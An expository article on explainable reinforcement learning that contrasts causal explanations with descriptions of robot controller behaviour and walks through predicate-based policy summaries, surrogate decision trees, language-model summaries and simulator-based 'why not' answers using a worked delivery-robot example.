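# Explaining why learned robot controllers act as they do

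## What separates explaining a controller from describing it

A robot controller is the rule that turns a robot's current situation into its next action. Engineers write some of these rules by hand. A learned controller, also called a policy, gets its rule from training, usually as the weights of a neural network and far less often as a table of numbers. Nobody can read such a rule the way they would read a program, so when the robot does something odd, its operators can watch it but can't point to the line of code responsible. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain why these robots, and other trained agents such as programs that play video games, act as they do.

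Researchers use the word "explanation" for both descriptions of a controller's behavior and accounts of its causes. A description specifies when the controller takes an action, for example that it turns left whenever the corridor ahead has a warning sign. It can be right in every case without identifying the cause. A causal explanation identifies what produced the action, and so implies what would have changed it.

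### Tasks, rewards and values

Most of this research models the robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a), a reward function R(s,a) and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function scores each step, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Planning or training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

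The Q-value Q(s,a) is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-values obey this equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. A robot with the right Q-values does best by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

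Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every step. The short route takes two steps but crosses a zone reserved for people, and the robot loses another 5 points for entering it. The detour takes four steps. With no discounting (γ = 1), entering the zone gives −6 immediately and leaves the robot one step from the delivery, in a position worth 9, so the Q-value is 3. The first step of the detour gives −1 and leaves the robot in a position worth 7, so the Q-value is 6, and the robot takes the detour.

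Now suppose the owners drop the penalty and lay a soft floor in the zone, so that the robot needs three steps for every one it took before. The short way then takes six steps and is worth 4, and the robot still goes round.

| The zone has | Short way | Detour | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| a penalty, normal floor | 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 | detour |
| no penalty, slow floor | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 | detour |
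| no penalty, normal floor | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 | short way |
| a penalty, slow floor | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | 6 | detour |

The robot goes round the zone both before and after the soft floor replaces the penalty, so any accurate summary of its policy stays the same. But the cause of the detour has moved from the reward function to the transition function. This matters to an owner who wants faster deliveries at night, when nobody is about. Lifting the penalty is enough in the original zone, but once the floor is soft, only a better floor will help.

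Rachum and colleagues make this kind of description precise by defining a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number for a policy that shows the behaviour more strongly. The number depends only on how likely the policy is to take each action. The probability of turning away at the edge of the zone is such a measure, and it equals 1 under both the penalty and the slow floor. Rachum and colleagues propose fixing the measure first and then asking why it is high. Some questions make sense only at the level of behaviour. In one of their examples, a music service answers a tenth of all requests with the same song. The habit needs explaining, even though no single choice of that song is strange.

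Some descriptions of a controller's behaviour can be mistaken for accounts of its mechanism. For example, a researcher can train a small decision tree to copy a network's choices and then read the tree, or can summarise a policy in predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is next to the zone". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that when a method reduces a network with memory to a small state machine, the agent acts as if it followed the machine but does not work that way inside.

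### Foils and interventions

In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Why?" has at least two good answers here. The robot could answer "how come?" by saying that the younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or "what for?" by saying that it is leaving the cold one for the user's trip later on. They argue that a readable policy shows only which action the system has learned for each state, and that the agent can add only that the action should maximise its total reward. For the delivery robot, that addition is true but useless in all four rows of the table.

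The pantry question implicitly includes "instead of the refrigerator." *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews how philosophers and psychologists understand explanation, and finds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, which is called the foil. A good answer cites a cause that is part of the history of what happened but not of the history of the foil, a condition that Rachum and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The delivery robot needed a charged battery to go round, but it would have needed one for the short way too, so the battery doesn't explain why it went round. The right cause to cite depends on the foil. The penalty explains why the robot went round rather than through. If the foil is staying in the depot, the explanation is the 10 points for delivering, and the penalty is irrelevant.

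Miller also reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with its cause. "It goes round on every trip" is such a generalisation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the idea behind most experiments: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because low air pressure produces both, but moving the needle by hand does not bring the storm. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor with the rest held fixed, and it has to be "surgical", so that any effect runs only through that factor. Patients may recover because somebody gave them a pill, even when the drug in it does nothing. Similarly, putting tape over the sign at the edge of the zone also darkens part of the camera image, so a robot that then drives in may be responding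 to the darkness. A piece of tape of the same size next to the sign would be a sensible control.

In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) sort robot explanations by the rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which are, from lowest to highest, seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y|x), the probability of y when we observe x. Doing concerns P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when we set x ourselves. Imagining concerns what would have happened in a past case if x had been different. Describing a controller requires only seeing, while answering "why did you do this instead of that?" requires imagining.

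Changing one factor at a time can still miss a cause. In the last row of the table, the zone has both a penalty and a slow floor. Removing only the penalty makes the short way worth 4, and repairing only the floor makes it worth 3. The robot still goes round in both cases, so neither factor passes the test, although together they keep the robot out. Formal definitions of a cause have to deal with cases like this.

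### Causes in the moment and causes in training

Some causes of a robot's behavior act while it is moving, such as a feature that its sensors pick up or an activation, meaning the numbers that a layer of the network produces while it processes an input. Others acted earlier. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, calls the first kind triggering causes and the second kind structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes that make the cursor respond to the mouse. For a trained delivery robot, the sight of the zone triggers the turn. The structuring causes lie in its training and depend on which of the two usual kinds it had.

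In reinforcement learning the robot tries out actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy according to the rewards that follow. Q-learning is the easiest version to follow by hand. It keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step, by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes as:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

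Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose all entries start at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the robot enters the zone, r is −6 and the entry for entering falls to −3. Later trips fill in the 9 one step further on, and the entry climbs towards 3. The finished table holds that 3 but not the penalty of 5, so it doesn't show whether a penalty or a slow floor produced the 3.

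The alternative is imitation, in which the policy learns from recorded demonstrations by a person or another controller. Milani and colleagues describe it as a classification problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label, and add that the learned policy may fail in situations the expert never met. Imitation needs no reward function. If human drivers always steered the delivery robot round the zone because their manager told them to, a network trained on the recordings will also go round it, and neither a penalty nor a floor will be the cause.

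Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mostly from demonstrations. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. It can stand in for a transition function that nobody can write down, and a robot can use it to test an action before taking it.

A planner uses rewards whenever it plans, because it computes its policy from an explicit model of the task that includes them. If somebody lowers the penalty from 5 to 1, the total for the short way becomes 7, and the robot crosses the zone the next time it plans. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) builds on this by treating the computation that solves the MDP as a causal system and searching it for the causes of an action.

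A trained network usually does not contain the penalties set in its reward function. Editing that function after training changes nothing, because the network does not use it to choose actions. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that this does not in itself make the network pursue reward. A robot that earned reward for putting rubbish in a bin may just have acquired the habit of grabbing rubbish it sees. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly and build no model of the task. He contrasts them with value iteration, a planning method that passes a distant reward back from state to state until the policy has to pursue it. The explanation "It went round because the zone has a penalty of 5" can therefore be literally true of a planner's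 decision, but for a trained network it is a claim about how training shaped its behaviour.

### Three tests for a proposed cause

The easiest test is to change the situation without changing the controller, for example by removing only the sign and seeing whether the robot still turns. Training often doesn't determine which feature a network responds to. If the goal is the only red object during training, as in one of Turner's examples, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects. Likewise, if the human-only zone always had a yellow floor during training, the robot may respond to the yellow paint rather than the sign.

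The altered situation has to be one that could occur. Saulières compares two generated screens that should show when an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man would have moved left instead of right. In one, Ms. Pac-Man has vanished from the maze, so the screen explains very little. However carefully it is done, removing the sign also cannot distinguish the penalty from the slow floor if the robot responds to the same sign in both cases.

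Changing the reward or the dynamics, then solving or training again, can show why a robot avoids a patch of floor. If the reward penalizes crossing the patch, the robot crosses it once the penalty is set to zero. When the robot avoids the patch because the floor there is slow, there is no penalty to remove, and the floor has to be repaired. A planner needs only one new computation for this test. A network has to be retrained, and two training runs can differ by chance alone, so careful experimenters train several networks under each reward before attributing the difference to the penalty. If the robot learned by imitation, they change the demonstrations instead.

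The remaining test changes the network's internal state while it runs. An activation that is high whenever the zone is in view may help to steer the robot, or it may only track the image without affecting the wheels. To test this, the activation is set to its usual low value while the zone is still in view. If the robot drives in, that is good evidence that the activation helped to produce the turn. If the robot still turns, the activation was not necessary, though another pathway may have made up for it. The test may be unfair if the replacement value is one the network never produces by itself, because such a value can disrupt everything downstream.

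Experimenters can also intervene on the action itself. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents a method that shifts a trained policy's actions before the agent executes them, and learns a simplified causal model of some outcome of interest. This can show which actions make an episode succeed or fail, but not why the policy chose them.

### Where surveys place rewards and transitions

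Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning mostly sort methods by what an explanation is about. Milani and colleagues use three classes: the features that affect a single action, the long-term behaviour of the policy, and "learning process and MDP". The third class covers the rewards, transitions and influential training examples that led to the current behaviour. Explanations of this kind generally need extra information or extra learning during training, so nobody can simply add them to a finished controller. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the field into methods that explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, with no separate class for transitions.

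Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, divides the same material between two classes. "Expected outcomes", a class of explanations for single actions, contains 31 works that justify an action by what should follow from it. Ten of these cite rewards, and eight of those ten split the reward into named parts. "Human-readable MDP", a class of explanations for whole policies, contains 49 works that make the task's states, transitions or rewards understandable. "I went round because crossing costs 5" is thus a forecast in Saulières's scheme and background history in that of Milani and colleagues. Both readings can be true of a planner, but the penalty can shape a trained network's policy without the network forecasting anything, in which case only the second reading is true.

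Research effort is also uneven. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers that explain policies, 105 that explain single actions, and 17 that explain why a policy developed as it did during training.

None of these classes shows whether anybody checked the cause. Milani and colleagues warn against using causal wording for methods that pick up only correlations. They also warn against rationalisations, which sound plausible but aren't based on how the agent decides. A faithful explanation, by contrast, reflects the process that produced the action. User studies are a poor way to tell the two apart, because a false reason can be as clear and convincing as a true one. They are also uncommon, and only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely within the field included one.

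## Describing a policy with predicates

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets a robot describe its policy in English and answer questions about it. The system handles hand-written rules, tables of Q-values and neural networks in the same way, because it uses only a record of what the robot did in each state. Researchers still build on it, and its steps are simple enough to follow by hand.

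### From a log to a sentence

The programmer first annotates the robot's code to mark which variables make up the state and which functions count as actions. As the robot runs, the annotated code logs each action and the state in which the robot took it.

The system then turns the log into a graph. The nodes are the states the robot visited, and the edges are the actions that took it from one state to another. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), which builds on this work, points out that such a graph uses counts to estimate P(a|s), the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and P(s′|a,s), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

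A raw state may be a list of coordinates and motor readings, which would be hard to understand in a sentence. So the programmer also writes a set of predicates. Each one is a small classifier that returns true or false for any state, with a phrase attached, such as "I am carrying a parcel". The system applies every predicate to each state, turning the state into a row of ones and zeros. States that differ only in ways no predicate captures become the same row.

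To describe when the robot takes an action, the system could read out every row in which it does so, but the list would be far too long. Hayes and Shah shorten it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. Their example has two predicates, C1 and C2. Suppose the robot acts when C1 is true and C2 is false, and also when both are false:

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

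The value of C1 makes no difference here, so the formula reduces to "not C2". The algorithm finds this by writing the two rows as 10 and 00 and, because they differ in only one place, merging them into –0, where the dash means "either". With more predicates, it keeps merging rows that differ in one place until no more can be merged, then picks a smallest set of merged rows that covers every case in which the robot acts. The system replaces the remaining predicates with their phrases and puts them into a sentence template.

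### Three kinds of question

The delivery robot of the previous section shows how the system answers. Suppose its log contains only four kinds of state:

| Sign ahead | Yellow floor ahead | Carrying a parcel | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | go round |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | go round |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | go straight |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | go straight |

To answer "When do you go round?", the system collects the states in which the robot usually goes round and looks for a formula that covers them and excludes the rest. The rows 111 and 110 merge into 11–, so the robot answers that it goes round when there is a sign ahead and the floor ahead is yellow.

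To answer "What do you do when you are carrying a parcel?", the system works in the other direction, finding the states where the predicate is true and listing the actions the robot takes there. In this log, the robot sometimes goes round and sometimes goes straight.

To answer "Why didn't you go straight?", the system starts from the state the user is asking about, say 111. It looks for similar states in which the robot usually does go straight, and reports the predicates that distinguish them from 111. Here it reports the sign and the yellow floor but not the parcel, because the robot also goes straight with a parcel.

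The log has no state with a sign and a grey floor, or with a yellow floor and no sign. Quine-McCluskey can treat these unseen combinations as "don't care" cases, including or excluding them to make the formula shorter. The formulas "when there is a sign ahead" and "when the floor ahead is yellow" then both fit the whole log and are equally short, so the choice between them could depend on the order in which the programmer listed the predicates.

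Real logs have many such gaps. Nine predicates allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and a log of 250 actions can cover fewer than half of them. Some of the missing combinations are physically impossible, so their absence doesn't matter. Others are situations the robot hasn't met yet.

### The three test tasks

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three controllers. The first was a policy learned as a table for a delivery task on a grid, with 9 predicates and 250 logged actions. The second was a neural network for the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 10 predicates. The third was hand-written code for inspecting parts, with 6 predicates.

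They compared the generated descriptions with an expert's. This is a reasonable check on whether the system picks out conditions that a knowledgeable person would mention, but it doesn't test whether those conditions cause the controller's actions. The pole-balancing description, for example, differs from the expert's. An expert knows how a pole falls and writes down what a sensible controller should respond to. The network may balance the pole in some other way, or the algorithm may have found a short combination of predicates that happened to fit the log. To find out, someone would have to experiment on the network, for instance by giving it two states that differ only in the angle of the pole.

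The inspection task is easier to judge because an engineer can read the code and see which conditions it tests. The other two tasks have no written answer to check against.

Hayes and Shah name fault diagnosis by non-experts as one use of the system, but they report no experiment with people. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether reading the system's answers helps co-workers predict the robot's behavior better or find faults faster.

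### What the word "because" rests on

One of the system's answers is "because I cannot reach the part". The answer is based on the reach predicate being false in the state the user asked about and true in similar states where the robot did act. Most listeners would take it to mean that the robot would have acted if the part had been within reach. That is a counterfactual claim, on the third rung of Pearl's ladder. The system's evidence is only on the first rung, association, because nobody moved the part to see whether the robot would then act.

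The answer may still be right, but parts that are out of reach may also tend to be at the edge of the camera image, where the controller may fail to detect them. Moving the part closer would then make the robot act and seem to confirm the answer, even though reach had nothing to do with it. A better test would bring the part within reach while keeping it at the edge of the image.

Another problem is that the controller may not take the predicates as input at all. The programmer writes them for the listener, and computes "within reach" from coordinates that the network may use quite differently. With different predicates, the same robot in the same state would give a different reason. A predicate can still be a good summary of inputs that do affect the controller's actions. Researchers can separately study whether a network's activations represent anything like "within reach" by looking for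 concepts inside it.

None of the three procedures uses the reward either, so they can't distinguish a robot that avoids the zone because of a penalty from one that avoids it because of a slow floor. The graph contains the transitions, where a slow floor could appear as extra steps, but no question template covers them.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object that such answers concern only immediate results and leave out the agent's goals. They have a person propose "desires", such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and use the graph to calculate how strongly the agent's behaviour at each moment points towards fulfilling one. An answer to "why would you take this action?" can then show how the action helps or hinders the goal. This comes closer to the "what for?" answers that Sakai and Nagai want from a robot. The method needs no access to the agent's reward function or internal state, so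 the goal is an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions this way may not be formally correct, but defend it as useful.

A good description can be useful even if it doesn't identify what causes the robot's actions. A co-worker who knows that the robot goes round whenever there is a sign can keep out of its way without knowing what makes it turn, as long as the situation resembles the ones in the log. Descriptions also help engineers find faults. If the robot reports that it cannot reach a part right in front of its gripper, the fault is probably in its sensing or in the predicate. If the same predicate values go with two different actions, the programmer has probably left out a predicate that matters, or the policy is partly random.

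### Teams of robots and irrelevant reasons

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to teams of robots and showed how a true description can cite irrelevant conditions. In one of their tasks, a drone and a ground vehicle have to cooperate to rescue a victim. The direct adaptation's answer to the question of when the drone rescues the victim is that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground vehicle does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. Neither the fire nor the obstacle affects the rescue, and the answer leaves out the ground vehicle's part in it. These predicates were enough for the algorithm because it only has to find ones that separate the states with a rescue from the states without one.

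Boggess and colleagues fix this by applying filters before the minimisation starts. The filters use a person's knowledge of the task to select the robots, predicates and joint actions relevant to the question. The answers improve a great deal, but the information about what a rescue depends on now comes from the person rather than the log.

They also tested the explanations on people, which Hayes and Shah did not. Each of the 116 participants used both kinds of explanation to answer questions about what the robots would do. On average, they got 2.3 out of 6 right with the direct adaptation and 5.2 with the filtered version. The low score isn't a direct measure of the original system, which describes one robot at a time and so has fewer irrelevant predicates to pick from.

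The filters also save time. The worst-case running time of Quine-McCluskey grows with 3ⁿ/ln n, where n is the number of true-or-false variables. This is about 26,000 for ten predicates, and about 134 million for three robots with six predicates each. In the search-and-rescue task, the unfiltered method answered a "when" question for three robots in 72 milliseconds. For four robots, it hadn't finished after an hour, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds.

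In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), the same researchers study teams in which each robot acts on its own local view, so it is often unclear from the logs which task came first. Their answers use "must" for conditions whose order is clear from the logs and "may" for the others. For example, task A must be completed before two robots can complete task C, and task B may need to be. In a study with 21 participants, people made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with those from an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method, which presents every condition as certain.

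"Must" is still a strong word for this kind of evidence, because a team that always does A first without needing to produces the same logs as a team that can't start C until A is done. Telling them apart requires having the robots attempt C before A is done. Methods that learn an action's preconditions by trying it in a simulator do something similar.

### Rule-based stand-ins

Hayes and Shah's predicates suit robots that choose from a short list of actions. But many robots have to choose a number, such as how hard to push, and "when do you push with a force of 0.37?" is not a useful question. A common approach today is instead to read a simpler copy of the controller, usually called a surrogate.

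In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) do this for neural networks with continuous actions. They run the network and cluster the states it visits, so that common situations don't crowd out rare ones. Then they add noise to the cluster centres, record the network's action in each resulting state, and fit a decision tree to these examples. Each branch tests a weighted sum of state variables against a threshold, and each leaf contains a linear formula for the action. They merge neighbouring leaves with similar formulas and simplify the conditions of the merged regions with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. Finally, they let the simplified model control the system, record the states where it departs from the network's behaviour, and train it again on those states.

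The simplest illustration is Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough energy to leave a valley. Two rules perform as well as the network. If x is the car's position and v is its velocity, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region of positions and velocities, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 everywhere else. These rules describe the policy much more exactly than a list of phrases, though reading them takes some mathematics.

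Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared the stand-in with the network in two ways on nine control tasks. Fidelity is the mean squared difference between the actions the two take in the same state. Performance is the stand-in's total reward divided by the network's. A stand-in can do well on fidelity but badly on performance, because small errors add up and lead it into states that the network would never have reached. To assess readability, they counted the parameters and had six language models grade the rules, but left a survey of people for later.

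They also used the rules to find weaknesses in the network, which works even if the network doesn't follow the rules. They took a rule for one side of a symmetrical task, mirrored it, and let it override the network on the other side. If the reward went up, the network had a weakness on that side. On a double pendulum task, the best mirrored rule raised the reward by 5%.

For controllers with a short list of actions, the usual measure is agreement, the share of states in which the stand-in and the original choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) uses it to compare decision trees with two kinds of regression. But high agreement can mean very little. In two of the games, one agent's recorded play contained only one action, so the researchers left out one of its stand-ins. Any stand-in that always chose that action would have agreed perfectly.

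How often a stand-in agrees with the original agent is also a poor guide to how well it performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one stand-in agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man agent on 82.9% of its actions and still played badly. Another agreed with a Road Runner agent on only 54.7% and played better than the original. A few wrong moves at critical moments can lose a game, while in many other states several moves are equally good.

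### Summaries by language models

Recent work uses language models instead of sentence templates. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) copy a policy into a decision tree, find the path that leads to the action being explained, and have a language model describe that path. They note that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality, and they offer the path as a basis for inferring a possible intent.

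Unusually, the researchers knew what each agent was trying to do, because their test agents followed hand-written strategies. With a trained network, there are no known intentions to check explanations against. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims either explored every room first or dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. Some of their moves fitted both strategies. An expert checked 20 of these ambiguous cases, ten from each agent, in which the two explored first. Explanations based on the tree gave the correct strategy in 90% of the cases, but the correct specific goal in only 35%. When the language model received raw records of states and actions instead of the path through the tree, it identified neither in any of the cases. The tree clearly helps, at least for agents whose strategies are simple enough to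 write by hand.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model instead of a tree. They run an agent for 50 episodes in a small grid world, turn every observation and action into a caption, and ask the model to summarise the agent's strategy. For comparison, six researchers watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the researchers' points, and 82% of the generated points were correct according to the researchers. Both scores gave half credit for partial matches.

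This shows only that the summaries describe the behaviour well, because the researchers had seen only the behaviour themselves. None of the researchers who judged one summary agreed with its statement that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Checking would happen inside the agent, and a log of positions and moves doesn't record it.

Readers can easily miss the difference. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video summary, but the written summaries gave no significant advantage when participants had to pick out the right agent from three videos. Admoni and colleagues' language model had filled in reasons that sounded natural, and people took them for the agent's own. One participant, who had noticed the agent turning at odd moments, wrote that "the summary explains why". Another believed that the text revealed the code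 the agent was using.

### Why a close match does not show a shared cause

A stand-in could match its controller in every possible state and still work differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a proof of this for tree ensembles, which are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. Any ensemble can be compiled into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. But the compiled tree reaches that output by following one path, so it doesn't show which of the original trees decided the result.

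In practice, stand-ins match less well, and their rules may contain quantities that the researchers chose. For a master's seminar project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a pole-balancing network. They gave the tree an extra input called "pole urgency", the angle of the pole plus a multiple of its angular velocity. The network never received this number. It might compute something similar from its own inputs, but the tree would use the extra input either way. Both controllers kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in every test episode, so their success rates didn't reveal that the network made small, smooth corrections while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right.

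The video game Pong provides the clearest case of a good description that cites the wrong cause. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down after the ball, so the paddle's height nearly always indicates the ball's height. The summary "I move up when the ball is above me" would therefore fit a trained agent very well in the ordinary game, even though it cites the ball instead of the paddle. Maps of the image regions that matter to the agent didn't reveal this reliance, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

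*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that an agent that easily beat its opponent could no longer return the ball once the opponent was made invisible, even though the ball was still visible. Hiding the paddle also produces a screen that the agent has never seen, which could confuse it for other reasons. Blüml and colleagues therefore offer a gentler change, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. A stand-in whose rules mention only the ball would play this version as before, but the agents it was supposed to explain play worse.

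## Answering "why not?" with learned preconditions and costs

A log records only what the robot did, but a simulator can show what would have happened if the robot had done what the user expected. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020; presented at ICLR 2022) uses a simulator to answer "why your plan and not mine?"

The user gives the foil as a complete list of actions, and the system runs it in the agent's model of the task. If an action fails or the foil doesn't reach the goal, the system names a missing precondition, a condition that must hold for an action to work. If the foil reaches the goal at a higher cost than the agent's plan, the system cites the cost. If the foil is at least as good as the agent's plan, the agent could switch to it.

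Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and the whole plan costs 20. If the user asks why the agent doesn't walk left, the system answers that it can move left only if there is no skull on the left. The researchers also added an attack action for illustration. If the user asks why the agent doesn't attack, the system answers that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

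The agent may have no concept of a skull, since it may work with pixels or the game's memory. Sreedharan and colleagues call this difference between the user's concepts and the agent's representation a vocabulary mismatch. Their method needs only a model that returns the next state and the cost for any state and action, so it can use a table, a neural network or an ordinary simulator. They assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. For tasks that involve chance, they suggest simulating the foil many times and explaining its best, worst or most likely run.

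### From the user's words to a partial model

The user lists the concepts that seem to matter in the task. These are like Hayes and Shah's predicates, except that the user chooses them and the system learns to recognise them. For each concept, the system trains a classifier on states where the concept holds and states where it doesn't. The classifier's input can be the state or the activations of the agent's network. The system also adds the negation of every concept, such as "no skull on the left".

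With these classifiers, the system can turn any simulator state into a list of the concepts that hold in it, and describe the preconditions and costs of actions using those concepts. It learns only the precondition or costs needed to answer the question, and only for states near the plan and the foil. It collects these states through random walks of limited length that start from states on the plan or the foil.

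Staying close to the plan can make the answer simpler. In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati note that a player with a sword can get past the skull, so the full precondition is "not next to a skull, or has a sword". The first screen has no sword, so "not next to a skull" is enough there, although it is false for the game as a whole.

### Finding the missing precondition

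Suppose the delivery robot's owners put a locked gate across the zone. A user asks why the robot didn't drive straight through. In the simulator, driving forward fails at the gate.

A missing precondition must be false in the state where the action failed, so the search starts with all the concepts that are false there. Suppose the failed action is driving forward, and these concepts are "no locked gate ahead", "no yellow floor ahead", "not carrying a parcel" and "battery above half". The system then tries driving forward in nearby states. Whenever the action succeeds, the system rules out any candidate that is false in that state, since a precondition would have to be true.

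| State where driving forward works | Candidate crossed out |
|---|---|
| corridor, with a parcel, battery full | not carrying a parcel |
| corridor, no parcel, battery low | battery above half |
| open gate, yellow floor ahead | no yellow floor ahead |

Only "no locked gate ahead" is left, so the system gives it as the answer. If it had ruled out every candidate, it would have reported that the list of concepts was incomplete.

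The system can rule out one of the two candidates only if the random walks reach a state where the gate is open. Otherwise, the locked gate and the yellow floor always occur together. The system chooses which action to try, but it doesn't set the gate and the floor separately. If none of the robot's actions can open the gate, longer walks won't help, and somebody would have to open it directly. That is possible in a simulator, but a finished log can't be changed.

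The system names only one missing precondition, because people prefer selective explanations. Its answer correctly explains why the foil fails, but the foil might still fail with the gate unlocked, for instance if the gap behind the gate is too narrow for the robot.

### Finding the cost

Now suppose the owners remove the gate and bring back the entry penalty. Each step costs 1 and entering the zone costs another 5, so the short way costs 7 and the detour costs 4. Both routes earn the same 10 points for delivery, so those points don't affect the comparison.

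To explain this briefly, Sreedharan and colleagues define an abstract cost function:

C_abs({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = the minimum of C(s, a) over all states s in which c₁, …, cₖ are true

This is the lowest cost that action a can have when the listed concepts hold, so the answers use "at least". The system estimates it as the lowest cost in its samples. Carrying a parcel doesn't explain a high cost, because driving forward with one sometimes costs only 1, but driving forward with the zone directly ahead always costs 6.

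The search goes through the foil step by step, choosing the concept that guarantees the highest minimum cost for each step, and adds up these costs. The short way costs at least 6 + 1 = 7, which is more than the 4 for the robot's own route, so the search stops. The robot can then answer that entering the zone costs at least 6 and the next step at least 1, while its own route costs 4. If single concepts don't bring the total above the cost of the robot's plan, the search allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on.

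If the sample is small, an explanation that says the cost is "at least" some amount can set that amount too high. The lowest cost in the sample is never below the true minimum, but it can be above it if the random walks missed a lower-cost case.

### What this adds to a list of conditions

Hayes and Shah's system would answer "why didn't you go straight?" with the sign and the yellow floor, whether the zone had a locked gate or a penalty. Sreedharan and colleagues' system gives a different answer in each case because it runs the foil, the route the person asked about, so the owners learn whether they need to unlock the gate or reconsider the penalty. Questions about foils are on the top rung of Pearl's ladder, where Marfil and colleagues place only three of the nine robot explanation systems they compare.

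The cost answer still doesn't separate rewards from transitions. Suppose the zone has a slow floor and no penalty, and the simulator assigns a cost of 3 to each move across it. The robot answers that the two moves cost at least 3 each, for a total of at least 6, compared with 4. A penalty would produce the same form of answer, so only a user who already knows what the numbers stand for can tell which one the zone has. One remedy, covered in a later section, is to split the reward into named parts.

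Designers also partly decide what counts as a failure. Sreedharan and colleagues let "failure" include broken safety rules as well as impossible moves. If the owners forbid the robot to enter the zone, the system could report a missing precondition even though nothing physically stops the robot.

### Confidence when classifiers make mistakes

If the system strictly eliminated candidates, one classifier error could rule out the true precondition. So it gives each candidate concept a probability and updates it whenever the action succeeds in a sampled state. A precondition must hold in every such state. The researchers assume that any other concept holds in those states as often as it does across all sampled states.

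Let q be the current probability that concept c is a precondition, and p the share of sampled states in which c holds. Let h be the chance that the classifier detects c when it is there, and f the chance that it reports c when it isn't. After the action works in a state where the classifier reports c, the new probability is:

q′ = q·h / (q·h + (1 − q)·(h·p + f·(1 − p)))

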